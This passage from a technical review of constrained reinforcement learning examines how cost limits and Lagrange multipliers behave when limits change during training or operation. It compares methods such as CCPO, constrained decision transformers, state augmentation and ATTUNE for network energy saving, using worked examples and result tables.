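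A fixed schedule cannot respond if the agent struggles with a new limit, so Sootla and colleagues also designed two controllers that adjust the limit during training. PI Simmer compares the measured cost with a scheduled limit and raises the working limit when the cost is low or lowers it when the cost is high. Q Simmer learns by trial and error whether to lower, keep or raise the limit. They tested both on a pendulum task in which every episode had to stay within the limit. The algorithm they used for training has no multiplier. It replaces the agent's reward with a penalty once the episode's cost reaches the limit.

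Both controllers reduced the number of episodes that broke the constraint, although an initial burst of violations remained. PI Simmer did better, but it also received a schedule in advance. Its integral term can wind up, because errors keep accumulating while the controller is allowed to change the limit only slightly each epoch. Without a correction, the controller kept making the largest allowed changes and stopped reacting to violations. Sootla and colleagues think such controllers may be unnecessary when the limit applies to average cost.

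### Relaxing the limit at a price

A trainer who doesn't know which limits are feasible can let the algorithm relax them. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attach a price to relaxation and search for the policy and the limit together. If the original limit is d, the relaxation is z and the price is qz², the problem becomes:

maximise J_R − qz², subject to J_C ≤ d + z.

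The algorithm changes z in proportion to λ − 2qz. The limit loosens when λ, the reward gained by allowing one more unit of cost, exceeds 2qz, the penalty for allowing that unit. The process settles when λ = 2qz, which Ding and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium.

In the running example, this gives a relaxation of z = (1 − d)/(1 + 2q), as long as the resulting cost is positive. With d = 0.3 and q = 1, the relaxation is 0.233, so the cost settles at 0.533. Raising q to 10 reduces the relaxation to 0.033. If the trainer mistakenly sets d to −0.1, the algorithm with q = 1 settles at a cost of 0.267 and a multiplier of λ = 0.733, whereas the standard update would keep raising λ.

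This is closely related to the shrinking multiplier of Ding and Lavaei. If z always has its best value for the current λ, then z = λ/(2q), and the multiplier update becomes

λ ← λ + α(J_C − d − λ/(2q)).

Shrinking the multiplier therefore has the same effect as allowing relaxation at a quadratic price, and a smaller shrinkage corresponds to a higher price.

The original limit also has less effect on the final cost. With q = 1, tightening d from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers that cost only from 0.667 to 0.533. The method suits negotiable limits, such as each user's share of a common budget, but is a poor choice when a law or a physical danger sets the limit.

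Ding and colleagues prove that after T updates, the average violation and the average reward loss, which includes the penalty for relaxing the limit, are both of order 1/√T. They measure the violation against the relaxed limit, so an agent can satisfy the guarantee while far exceeding the original limit.

The experiments use problems with few states, including the monitoring task in which an agent divides its time between a base and two regions. The researchers deliberately started with requirements that no policy could meet. The algorithm relaxed the two requirements by different amounts, depending on how difficult each was. In a larger version of the task, a method without relaxation produced a policy that neglected the base, while the resilient policy visited all three areas and earned more reward. These tests show recovery from infeasible starting limits, but none changes the original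 limit during training.

### Entropy targets in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic offers more direct evidence on schedules, although it constrains randomness instead of safety. It requires the policy's average entropy to stay above a target. The temperature, which weights entropy in the objective, is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It rises when entropy is below the target and falls when entropy is above it. Lowering the target relaxes the constraint.

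*Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) sets the entropy target to its highest possible value and then lowers it in stages. The algorithm tracks a running mean and standard deviation of the policy's entropy. When the mean has stayed close to the target with little variation, the algorithm multiplies the target by 0.9. This lets the entropy settle after each change before the next one begins.

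Xu and colleagues compared this schedule with three constant targets, at 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum entropy, in 24 environments, most of them Atari games. Each result averages three runs of a million steps. The schedule had the highest average score in 8 environments, and in one of them its lead was about 1 point in 4,700. The 50% target also came first in 8, although Xu and colleagues say that no constant target did as well as the schedule. The schedule may save a trainer from searching for a good constant, but these results do not show that it beats a moderate one.

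Waiting for the entropy to settle before lowering the target helped in *Ms. Pac-Man*. When Xu and colleagues instead lowered the target at fixed times, from 98% of the maximum to 75%, 50%, 25% and 1%, the temperature became extremely high early in training, and the agent scored much lower than with the adaptive schedule. The high first target probably caused this by forcing the agent to act almost at random long after it had begun to learn which actions were better. Tightening a cost limit at fixed times carries a similar risk if the agent has not yet met the previous limit.

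### What to carry over at a change

The trainer should usually keep the existing policy when the limit changes, since it already performs the task and its cost is often close to the new limit. However, Xu and colleagues warn that a policy that becomes nearly deterministic early in training is hard to change later. Before tightening the limit, the trainer can check that the agent still tries lower-cost actions often enough to learn from them.

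Separate critics for reward and cost also remain valid when the limit changes. Bohez and colleagues combine the two predictions using the current multiplier, so a new multiplier affects the policy update immediately. A single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost can mislead the policy after λ changes. Suppose a risky action has a predicted reward of 12 and a cost of 10, and a safe one has a reward of 6 and no cost. At λ = 0.5, the risky action is worth 7 and the safe one 6. At λ = 0.7, the risky action is worth only 5, but the old critic still values it at 7, so the policy update favours it until the critic has learned the new values.

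Soft actor-critic needs additional care because its critic usually includes the entropy bonus at the current temperature. If a tighter limit makes the policy less random, the temperature has to adjust, which changes any predictions that include the bonus. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) uses separate critics for the task and the constraint, and updates the constraint's multiplier separately from the temperature.

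How quickly the policy responds to a new multiplier also matters. Xu and colleagues tried their schedule with soft Q-learning, which computes the policy directly from the critic and the temperature. In the game *Seaquest*, the agent's reward fell to zero after the target dropped, because the sudden change in temperature immediately changed the policy. A separate policy network learns the new behaviour gradually, which gives the critic a steadier target.

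Replay data, the stored experience that some algorithms learn from, stays useful if each record keeps reward and cost separate, because the trainer can then combine them with the new λ. If the agent observes its remaining budget, as in Simmer, the trainer also has to correct the stored observations. For example, an agent that had used 8 of a budget of 25 had 17 left, but under a limit of 15 it would have had 7. The multiplier update should use only recent episodes, since older ones reflect the cost of earlier policies.

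The optimiser's stored state can make λ respond too slowly or too strongly. As noted earlier, Adam can delay the rise of λ after a long period under a loose limit. After a long period of almost zero violation, it can raise λ too strongly, because it divides each step by the recent gradient size, which is then very small. If the limit suddenly tightens and the violation stays constant for ten updates, Adam with a learning rate of 0.035 raises λ by about 1.9. Resetting Adam's state for the multiplier reduces the rise to 0.35. The difference is smaller when cost measurements are noisy.

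The trainer should, by contrast, keep the accumulated integral when the limit changes, unless a better estimate is available to replace it. Suppose the limit in the running example drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and a restart also resets λ from 0.5 to zero. The agent temporarily faces no penalty for cost, so its cost rises to about 0.595 before it starts to fall. The positive violation is 34.1, more than twice the 16.2 when λ is kept.

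Some implementations store the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive without projection. A long period under a loose limit can then leave it far too small. Xu and colleagues saw the temperature shrink exponentially in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the entropy target was 0.022 and the policy's entropy never fell below about 0.1. If the logarithm falls by 0.001 per update for 5,000 updates, the multiplier shrinks by a factor of about 150, and recovering at the same rate takes another 5,000 updates. Bohez and colleagues keep the logarithm between fixed bounds, which limits how long recovery can take.

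## Policies that take the limit as an input

Once training ends, the designer usually keeps the policy network and discards the multiplier λ. The network's weights no longer change and its only input is the state, so a new limit cannot affect what the agent does. Keeping the final λ would not help, because λ affected the policy only through updates during training.

A limit-conditioned policy takes the limit d as a second input. During training it learns how to act under a range of limits, so the operator can later switch between them by changing d. In the running example, the ideal policy of this kind is θ = d. When the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the speed drops in the same step and doesn't overshoot, because no multiplier has to adjust. The positive violation is zero instead of 16.2.

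An operator could instead store a separate policy for each of several limits, but each policy needs its own training run, and some limits will fall between the stored ones. Averaging the actions of the two nearest policies works in the running example, where speeds of 0.2 and 0.4 average to the right speed for a limit of 0.3. In other tasks, averaging can fail. If one policy steers left around a hazard and the other steers right, the averaged action steers the vehicle straight into it.

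### How CCPO fills in the limits between training runs

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CCPO, which collects data under a few limits and learns a policy for all the limits in a range. It has three parts:

1. Several agents act in the environment, each under its own limit, and record their experience. The main experiments use limits of 20, 40 and 60.
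2. Two critics learn to predict future reward and future cost for any state, action and limit.
3. For many different limits, the algorithm uses the critics to compute better action probabilities. It then trains one network, with the limit as an input, to reproduce them.

The critics have to predict values for limits under which no agent has collected data. CCPO therefore writes each prediction as

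Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d).

Here ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the limit. The features are the same for all limits, so the critics can learn them from every limit's data.

The theory also assumes that each weight is a polynomial in d plus a normally distributed error. In the running example, the best policy has a reward return of d − d²/2 and a cost return of d. Values at three limits up to 1 determine both curves, so predictions for other limits in that range would be exact. Above 1, the constraint no longer binds, so the true curves are flat, but the polynomials keep changing. At d = 1.2, the predicted cost return is 1.2 instead of 1.

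Under these assumptions, Yao and colleagues bound both the critics' error and the policy's violation at a chosen confidence level. If the training limits are spread evenly over the range, the bound shrinks as a power of the number of limits, and the exponent increases with the polynomial's degree. The assumption about the error is doubtful because fitting a smooth polynomial to a curve with a corner produces systematic error, which does not average out as random error does when the number of training limits grows. As noted earlier, V* has corners in any finite CMDP whose limits do not all share one multiplier.

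A multiplier reappears in the third part. For each limit, the improved probability of an action is proportional to

π(a | s, d) exp[(Q_r − λQ_c)/η],

where Q_r and Q_c are the predicted reward and cost. The constant η controls how far the probabilities move from the current policy. A convex optimisation finds λ and η so that the predicted cost stays within d, and a new limit gives a new λ without any accumulated violation.

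For example, a robot currently chooses between two routes with equal probability. The critics predict a cost of 40 for the fast route and 10 for the slow one, and the fast route earns 6 more reward. To use a limit of 20 fully, the robot should take the fast route a third of the time. With η fixed at 2, this requires λ = 0.246. For a limit of 30, it should take the fast route two-thirds of the time, which requires λ = 0.154. The network learns both mixes and, after training, produces them directly from the limit d.

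### What CCPO achieved in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated robot tasks. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for leaving a corridor or going too fast. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving in a circle that is partly outside the safe region.

They compared it with two kinds of baseline. One adds the limit to the state and trains with a standard Lagrangian method under the same three limits. The other averages the actions of the two nearest single-limit policies. The table gives the average reward at limits outside the training set, with the average positive violation in brackets. The violation is the excess cost per episode, averaged over five seeds with 50 episodes each.

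| Task | CCPO | Limit added to state (SAC) | Averaged policies (PPO) | Averaged policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 699 (0.8) | 767 (6.3) | 668 (3.4) | 699 (5.6) |
| Car, circle | 402 (1.5) | 331 (12.7) | 438 (11.1) | 461 (9.1) |
| Drone, circle | 626 (0.5) | 699 (15.0) | 343 (0.2) | 292 (7.2) |
| Drone, run | 456 (0.3) | 355 (10.0) | 387 (11.2) | 464 (60.4) |
| Ant, run | 660 (3.3) | 626 (7.8) | 620 (6.7) | 605 (0.03) |

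CCPO had the lowest violation in three tasks. In the other two, one of the averaged baselines had a lower violation but also a lower reward. Simply adding the limit to the state worked poorly, which suggests that a network does not reliably learn what the limit means from only three examples. Averaging performed worst on the running drone. Even with six training limits instead of three, the TRPO version of averaging had an average violation of 12.5 across the first four tasks, compared with 0.7 for CCPO with three.

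Much of the difference comes from the critics. Without their factored form, CCPO's violation at new limits rose from 0.5 to 7.7 for the circling drone and from 3.3 to 12.0 for the ant, but hardly changed for the ball. CCPO needs more computation than a primal-dual method because it solves an optimisation problem for each limit.

### Errors away from the training limits

CCPO's violation was slightly higher at new limits than over all tested limits in four of the five tasks, and slightly lower for the car. For the ball, it averaged 0.83 at new limits and 0.59 overall. Yao and colleagues describe testing every fifth limit from 10 to 70, which would make ten of the thirteen limits new. The ball's overall average would then be at least 10/13 of 0.83, or 0.64, rather than 0.59, so the published averages probably cover a different set of limits.

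These averages also combine limits between the training values with limits outside them, where errors should be larger. A simple case shows why. Let the cost be the square of the speed, so that the right speed for a limit d is √d. A quadratic in d that matches the right speeds at limits of 20, 40 and 60 gives the following costs elsewhere:

| Requested limit | Realised cost | Error |
|---|---|---|
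| 5 | 7.8 | +57% |
| 10 | 11.5 | +15% |
| 30 | 29.7 | −1% |
| 50 | 50.3 | +1% |
| 70 | 68.8 | −2% |

The mapping is almost exact between the training limits but quickly becomes unsafe below them. Operators often care most about tight limits, so the training limits should include the tightest one the agent may have to meet.

### Learning the mapping from fixed data

Other work on limit-conditioned policies, some of it concurrent with CCPO, trains the agent offline, on a fixed set of recorded episodes. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats control as sequence prediction. Its model, CDT, predicts the next action from the recent states and actions and two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. In training, the targets are the actual reward and cost over the rest of each recorded episode, so the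 model learns to imitate what past agents did when, say, 10 units of cost were still to come.

The operator can easily request an impossible combination of reward and cost. If the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 60, the model has no example of earning 80 at that cost, and it may exceed the limit to get closer to 80. Liu and colleagues add copies of the best safe episodes to the data and label them with impossible targets, so that the model learns to prioritize the cost target over the reward target. In five tasks with a limit of 10, the average cost was 0.72 times the limit with this addition and 1.54 times the limit without it.

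When Liu and colleagues varied the cost target within the range of the data, the realised cost followed the target and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest cost in the data, the realised cost levelled off, so the agent remained safe but did not use the full limit.

Liu and colleagues argue that Lagrangian training needs a fixed limit because changing it could make the multiplier unstable. But they collected their data with the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues while gradually raising the limit, from 5 to 80 in most tasks. Their stronger argument is that a cost estimate biased slightly low makes an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit, whereas adding a constant to every reward estimate does not change which policy looks best.

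*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also conditions a sequence model on the remaining cost. It generates several possible actions, discards those that fail a safety check and chooses the remaining action with the highest expected return.

#### Results from 2026

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far a model like CDT can miss its targets. The bound is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the probability that an episode in the data has exactly the requested reward and cost. If α falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times larger. As printed, however, the inequality limits only how far the realised cost can fall below the target, while a safety guarantee would need to limit how far the cost can exceed it.

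RCDT adds a cost penalty, a reward critic and larger weights on good episodes to CDT's training. A multiplier sets the penalty during training but is not used afterwards. Averaged over three limits, RCDT had lower cost and higher reward than CDT in all three groups of tasks. Its average cost still exceeded the limit in 5 of 34 tasks, reaching 2.46 times the limit in the worst.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) presents BCRL, which first ignores reward and learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action. It then learns to maximise reward using only actions whose lowest future cost fits within the remaining budget. Training draws a random budget for every recorded step, so the policy can learn about many limits from a single step.

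The table compares BCRL with CDT and CCAC, a constraint-conditioned actor-critic that Guo and colleagues published in 2025. It gives the average normalised reward and, in brackets, the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Tasks | CDT | CCAC | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (21) | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.41 (3.18) | 0.38 (0.57) |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.54 (1.07) | 0.58 (0.67) |
| Driving (9) | 0.42 (0.80) | −0.06 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.81) |

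CCAC far exceeded the limit in Safety Gym and barely drove in the driving tasks. These results come from researchers testing a competing method, and such results can vary. For example, on the same eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, Bai and colleagues measured a cost of 0.77 for CDT, which counts as safe, while Brahmanage and Kumar measured 1.04.

Averaging over limits can also hide violations. Bai and colleagues use limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gym. If a policy had a cost of 34 whatever limit it was given, its cost divided by the limit would be 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43. The average is just below 1, so the policy would count as safe, although it exceeds the limit of 20 by 70%. Plots of realised cost against requested limit, such as those of Liu and colleagues, are a better test of whether a policy responds to the limit.

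Brahmanage and Kumar also trained the methods on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. BCRL succeeded in 88% of runs and CCAC in none. However, BCRL's ships came into close quarters with others at a rate of 0.26, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for the other learned methods and 0.30 in the expert data.

### A limit of 20 and a cost of 23

All these methods depend on the learned mapping from the requested limit to behaviour. In the example of the robot with two routes and a limit of 20, the critics predicted costs of 40 and 10, so the policy takes the fast route a third of the time. If the true costs are 15% higher, at 46 and 11.5, the realised cost is 23, which is above the limit.

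It stays at 23 because the policy's inputs have not changed. The total violation grows by 3 per episode and reaches 3,000 after 1,000 episodes. The violation could come from a biased critic, sparse data near the requested limit, or hazards that have grown since training. Yao and colleagues' bound would not cover the last case, because it assumes the agent acts in the environment it learned from.

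In the running example, after the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the standard update accumulates a positive violation of 16.2 before settling at the correct cost. A limit-conditioned policy with a 15% error settles immediately at 0.345. Its total violation is lower at first but passes 16.2 after 360 updates. With a 1% error, this would take 5,400 updates. A limit-conditioned policy is therefore most attractive when the limit changes often and the mapping is accurate.

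If a policy given a limit of 20 incurs a cost of 23, the operator can enter a lower limit to compensate. A limit of 20/1.15, or about 17.4, gives a cost of 20 if the policy always exceeds its limit by 15%. If the policy instead exceeds every limit by 3 units, the cost is 20.4, and the operator has to adjust the limit again. An online multiplier could make these corrections automatically.

Noise in episode costs makes it hard to detect that a policy exceeds its limit. If single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 15, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.5. With a limit of 20 and a true average cost of 23, the measured average would typically be only two standard errors above the limit. Over those 100 episodes, the policy would have exceeded the limit by a total of about 300 units.

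### When the limit changes within an episode

CCPO's policy takes the cost limit for the whole episode as its input. Suppose a robot has a limit of 25 for a 1,000-step episode and has used 15 after 500 steps. The operator then lowers the limit to 20, which leaves 5. Given 20 as its input, the policy behaves as it would in any episode with that limit and incurs about 10 more if costs arise evenly, for a total of 25. To stay within 20, the operator would have to enter 10, the full-episode limit that corresponds to 5 in the second half. That conversion fails if most of the hazards are near the end.

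CDT takes the remaining allowance as input, so the operator can enter 5 directly. If the new limit were 12, the robot would already have exceeded it by 3. The allowance would be −3, which no recorded episode contains, and the safest choice would be to enter zero. In the published tests of CDT and RCDT, the operator sets the target before the first step, so neither model has been tested on a sudden cut in the limit.

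Tracking the remaining allowance also lets the agent partly correct for earlier overuse. Suppose an episode with a limit of 20 has ten equal parts, and in each part the agent uses 15% more than an even share of its remaining allowance. It uses 2.3 instead of 2 in the first part, which leaves 17.7 for the other nine and reduces each later share. Its total is about 20.2, compared with 23 if every share had stayed at 2.

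This correction works only if the agent observes costs promptly and can still avoid later ones. Liu and colleagues list the need for immediate cost measurements as a limitation of CDT. The correction also restarts in each episode, so errors in the policy's mapping persist. Even with the correction, CDT exceeded the limit in Safety Gym, where Bai and colleagues measured an average cost above 1, as did Brahmanage and Kumar.

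#### Budgets when luck matters

Subtracting each cost from the allowance can leave the agent with no acceptable action when outcomes are random. For example, an agent with 20 left may take a step that costs nothing and leads with equal probability to a safe state, where it can avoid all further cost, or a dangerous one, where its expected cost is at least 24. The lowest expected cost before the step is 12, which is within the allowance. But if the agent reaches the dangerous state, it still has only 20 left, so no action there meets the limit.

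Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by carrying forward the slack, which is the allowance minus the lowest expected future cost. Without discounting, their rule is

new allowance = lowest expected cost from the new state + slack after the chosen action.

The slack here is 20 − 12 = 8, so the new allowances are 8 in the safe state and 32 in the dangerous one, which still average 20. A policy that respects these allowances provably meets the limit on expected cost if the limit is feasible and the lowest costs are exact. Single episodes can still cost more than 20. In a small grid world, the method matched the best possible policy when movement was deterministic and earned slightly less reward than that policy when movement was random.

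The slack also indicates how far an operator can tighten the limit during an episode. With a slack of 8, a cut of 5 reduces the allowance in the dangerous state from 32 to 27, which still covers the expected cost of 24. A cut of 10 would reduce it to 22, which is below the expected cost. This calculation depends on the same learned estimates as the policy. If the true lowest cost in the dangerous state is 15% higher, at 27.6, no policy can meet the limit even after a cut of 5.

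## Policies that take the multiplier as an input and keep updating it

A multiplier-conditioned policy takes the multiplier λ as input instead of the cost limit d. Its weights stay fixed after training, but an update rule keeps adjusting λ from the measured cost, as it did during training. The policy can therefore respond when its measured cost differs from the limit, which a limit-conditioned policy cannot do.

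In the running example, the ideal policy of this kind sets the speed to θ = 1 − λ, with a minimum of zero. Suppose the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3 while λ is 0.5. The violation raises λ, and the speed falls in the same update because the policy has already learned how to act at the higher value. With α = 0.04, each update removes 4% of the remaining gap between the cost and the new limit, so the cost after n updates is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.96ⁿ.

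After tightening, the cost never falls below the new limit, and the positive violation is 5 instead of 16.2. Relaxing the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 causes no violation, compared with 11.2 under the standard method. The standard method oscillates because its policy responds slowly to λ, whereas here the policy responds immediately. A larger dual step size therefore helps much more here. At α = 0.5, the positive violation for tightening is 0.4, while the standard update with η = 0.01 could not get below about 12.7. If α exceeds 1, the cost alternates above and below the limit, and if α exceeds 2, these swings grow.

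The update also compensates for errors in the policy. If the agent drives 15% too fast at every λ, the multiplier settles at 0.739 instead of 0.7, and the cost still settles at 0.3.

### Training over many multipliers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this approach state augmentation because it treats the multiplier λ as part of the state. In training, the algorithm draws a starting state and a value of λ at random, holds λ fixed, and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the policy improvement. Over many draws, one network learns a good policy for each λ in the sampled range.

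In operation, the agent starts with λ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy for T₀ time steps with the current λ as its input.
2. Average the cost over those steps.
3. Replace λ by [λ + α(average cost − d)]₊.

The limit appears only in step 3, so an operator can change it without having trained the policy on any particular limit. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) claim in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* that such policies can handle any limit. They tested this in a simulated district of buildings that share a power grid, with average grid use limited to 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of peak demand. The same trained policies worked at the three looser limits, but at 20% the buildings postponed more and more of their demand. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues take this as a sign that the 20% limit was infeasible. The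 claim would be more accurate if it covered only feasible limits whose multipliers lie within the trained range.

They also trained 414 policies with fixed multipliers, one for grid use and another for unmet demand. Only seven met a limit of 27% without letting postponed demand grow.

In the monitoring problem, an agent divides its time between a base and two regions. When a region's multiplier passed 1, an agent that took λ as an input switched to the new best policy in the same batch. An ordinary primal-dual method took about 8,000 more batches to learn the new behaviour, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime. The primal-dual run used a dual step size 200 times smaller, so its delay in batches exaggerates the difference in speed.

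### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the method works in the long run if the policy maximises the Lagrangian at every λ and three further assumptions hold:

- Some policy keeps its average cost below the limit by a positive margin.
- The cost of a single step never differs from the limit by more than a constant B.
- The average over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost.

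The long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability one. The long-run average reward is within αB²/2 of the best that the limit allows, where α is the dual step size (η_λ in the paper). For example, if each step costs between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.3, B is 0.7. With α = 0.04, the agent loses at most about 0.01 of reward per step on average. With several constraints, the proof gives this result only if B bounds the norm of the vector of excesses.

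The third assumption fails if the agent's situation at the start of a batch depends on what it did under the previous λ. For instance, a robot may begin a cautious batch in the middle of a hazard. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that a long enough T₀ makes the resulting bias small, under a further assumption about the shape of the dual function. However, a longer T₀ also means λ is updated less often.

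The guarantee does not restrict the cost in any finite period. An agent could exceed the limit by 0.2 for its first million steps and then meet it exactly, and its long-run average cost would still equal the limit. It may also switch between policies forever, as in the earlier two-action problem, and keep adding to its positive violation.

The link between signed violation and λ bounds the average excess over N updates by the net rise in λ divided by αN. If λ stays between 0 and 2 and α is 0.04, the average excess is at most 0.5 over 100 updates and 0.005 over 10,000. For the same reason, the agent meets the limit in the long run whenever λ stays bounded, even if training was imperfect, but the guarantee on reward needs a well-trained policy.

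In a test with four regions to monitor, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. These requirements stayed the same throughout, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met them.

### ATTUNE and the choice of training multipliers

Mobile network operators can save energy by switching off radio cells when traffic is light, but the remaining cells may then be too busy to serve everyone. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) applies state augmentation to this problem and changes the limit during operation. O-RAN (Open RAN) is a set of standards that lets applications from different vendors control parts of the same network.

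The simulated network has seven cells and 100 users. One application saves energy by switching cells on and off, and another moves users between cells to balance the load. The cost is service degradation, the share of users who have no coverage or receive less than 80% of the data rate they need. The method, ATTUNE, gives λ only to the energy-saving application. The load balancer has its own reward, although its actions also affect the cost. Each 3,600-second cycle represents a day, and λ changes once per cycle.

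Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not specify which multipliers to sample in training, and the choice affected Ko and colleagues' results. When Ko and colleagues sampled from 0.4 to 15, the policies saved energy well, but with most seeds they could not reach the full range of degradation levels from about 3% to 10%. Sampling from 0.1 to 50 covered more levels but reduced the energy saving by 7 to 9 percentage points. Only 28% of these samples produced degradation between 3% and 10%, so the applications trained mostly on conditions that the operator would never want.

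ATTUNE samples targets instead of multipliers. It keeps a table of six target levels of degradation, from 2.5% to 13%, with a multiplier for each. After a warm-up phase, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a target at random and find its multiplier by interpolating between table entries on a logarithmic scale.
2. Multiply the result by a random factor, typically between about 0.6 and 1.6, and hold it fixed for one cycle.
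3. Train both applications on the cycle's data.
4. Raise a table entry's multiplier if the degradation measured near its target was too high, and lower it if it was too low.

The fourth step is needed because the same multiplier produces different degradation as the policies improve. With this table, about two-thirds of the samples fell between 3% and 10%, and all five seeds could reach every level tested. Energy savings were within 0.4 percentage points of those from policies trained separately for each limit, and the differences were not statistically significant.

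### The multiplicative update

In operation, ATTUNE measures the average degradation J_C over a cycle and then replaces λ by

λ × exp(α(J_C − d)/d),

where d is the target. With α = 0.5 and a target of 5%, a measured degradation of 6% raises λ by about 11%, and one of 10% raises it by 65%. The logarithm of λ changes by α times the relative violation, so this is integral control of log λ. It suits this problem because the right multipliers for different targets differ by more than a factor of ten.

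λ responds faster when the target tightens than when it loosens. If the target drops from 5% to 3% while degradation is still 5%, the first update raises λ by 40%. If the target then returns to 5% while degradation is 3%, the first update lowers λ by 18%. Degradation cannot be negative, so no update can lower log λ by more than α, which is 0.5.

ATTUNE also keeps λ within a fixed range, from the lowest multiplier in the table divided by about 2.7 to the highest multiplied by about 2.7, unless a training bound is tighter. This prevents windup and mostly keeps the policy's input close to its training values. If the range spans a factor of 50, for example, λ can move from the top to the bottom in as few as eight updates. But if no multiplier in the range meets the target, λ stays at one end and the error remains.

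Without clipping at the ends of the range, the average of J_C − d over N cycles is exactly

d × (final log λ − initial log λ)/(αN).

This is the logarithmic version of the signed-violation identity, and it holds for any sequence of measurements. Clipping at the top adds to the average excess, and clipping at the bottom reduces it.

#### Response time and fluctuation

Near the target, each update removes a fraction αs of the remaining error in log λ, where the sensitivity s is the relative fall in degradation per unit increase in log λ. The error therefore shrinks by 63% in about 1/(αs) cycles. At a target of 5%, the trained table gives s ≈ 0.33, so with α = 0.5 this takes about six cycles.

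A larger α speeds up the response but also makes λ more sensitive to measurement noise. When αs is small, halving the response time increases the fluctuation of log λ by about 41%. For ATTUNE, the theory predicts a standard deviation of 0.45 in log λ over 30 cycles, and Ko and colleagues measured 0.46. The multiplier thus typically rose or fell by a factor of about 1.6 even when nothing had changed.

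At a target of 3%, the typical fluctuation is large enough for λ to reach the end of its range occasionally, so clipping affects tight targets more.

These fluctuations could make cells switch on and off more often. In the simulations, each cell had to stay on or off for at least 300 seconds, so it could change at most 12 times per cycle. Cells did not switch significantly more often than with fixed multipliers at the same level of degradation.

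### Changing the target, the load and the partner

Ko and colleagues ran five seeds for 240 cycles each, with a change every 40 cycles. The target dropped from 5% to 3%, then returned to 5%. The number of users then dropped from 100 to 75 and returned to 100. Finally, a load balancer from a different training run replaced the original one. The multiplier carried over at every change.

In the last 10 cycles of each stage, at least four of the five ATTUNE seeds were within half a percentage point of the target. A comparison policy looked up a new multiplier in the table when the target changed, but otherwise kept it fixed regardless of measured degradation. After the load dropped, this policy's degradation stayed at 1.9%, well below the 5% allowed, and it saved about 35% of energy, compared with 41% for ATTUNE. After the change of partner, all five ATTUNE seeds were close to the target, but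 only one of the comparison policy's seeds was.

Adjustment was slow. The median time to reach the target was 11 cycles after the change of partner, and 18 to 19 cycles after the load changes and the return to the looser target. The shortest measurable time was 10 cycles, because the test averaged over 10 cycles after the change. With only 20 cycles between changes, two of five seeds met the criterion after the target was relaxed or the load fell. If each cycle were a day, the slower adjustments would take nearly three weeks.

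Ko and colleagues plot the degradation during these transitions but do not add up the violation. The identity above gives an estimate of its signed total. The slower changes moved log λ by about 2. When the load returned to 100 users, λ had to rise, so the excess over the 5% target would total 0.05 × 2/0.5 = 0.2, equivalent to 20 cycles at 6%. For the tightening to a 3% target, the total would be 0.12. When the load fell or the target was relaxed, λ had to fall, and the delay wasted energy instead of reducing service quality.

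When a change of target is announced, an operator could shorten the wait by presetting λ to the table's value for the new target, like presetting the integral term of a PID controller. This does not help when the load or partner changes unannounced, because the table's values come from the training conditions.

#### Fixed and corrected inputs

A separate set of tests compared policies that take the multiplier as an input with policies that take the limit, each with and without correction. The limit-conditioned policy followed the idea of CCPO but used ATTUNE's training procedure, so the results do not measure CCPO's performance. Its corrected version lowered the limit given to the policy when degradation was too high and raised it when degradation was too low. The table counts the cases that ended within half a percentage point of the target.

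| Condition | λ input, updated (ATTUNE) | λ input, fixed | Limit input, fixed | Limit input, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original partner, three targets | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 50, 75 or 100 users | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| New partner | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Feedback mattered much more than the choice of input. With fixed inputs, the policies missed the target in most cases even when the partner and load were the original ones, so the trained mapping alone was not accurate enough. At the same degradation, the corrected limit input saved about 0.5 percentage points less energy than ATTUNE.

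All six of ATTUNE's misses under varying load were below the target. With 50 users, λ often reached the bottom of its range, so the policy could not switch off as many cells as the limit allowed. ATTUNE still saved 46.9% of energy with 50 users and 40.7% with 75, about seven percentage points more in each case than ACCORD, the group's earlier method with a fixed policy.

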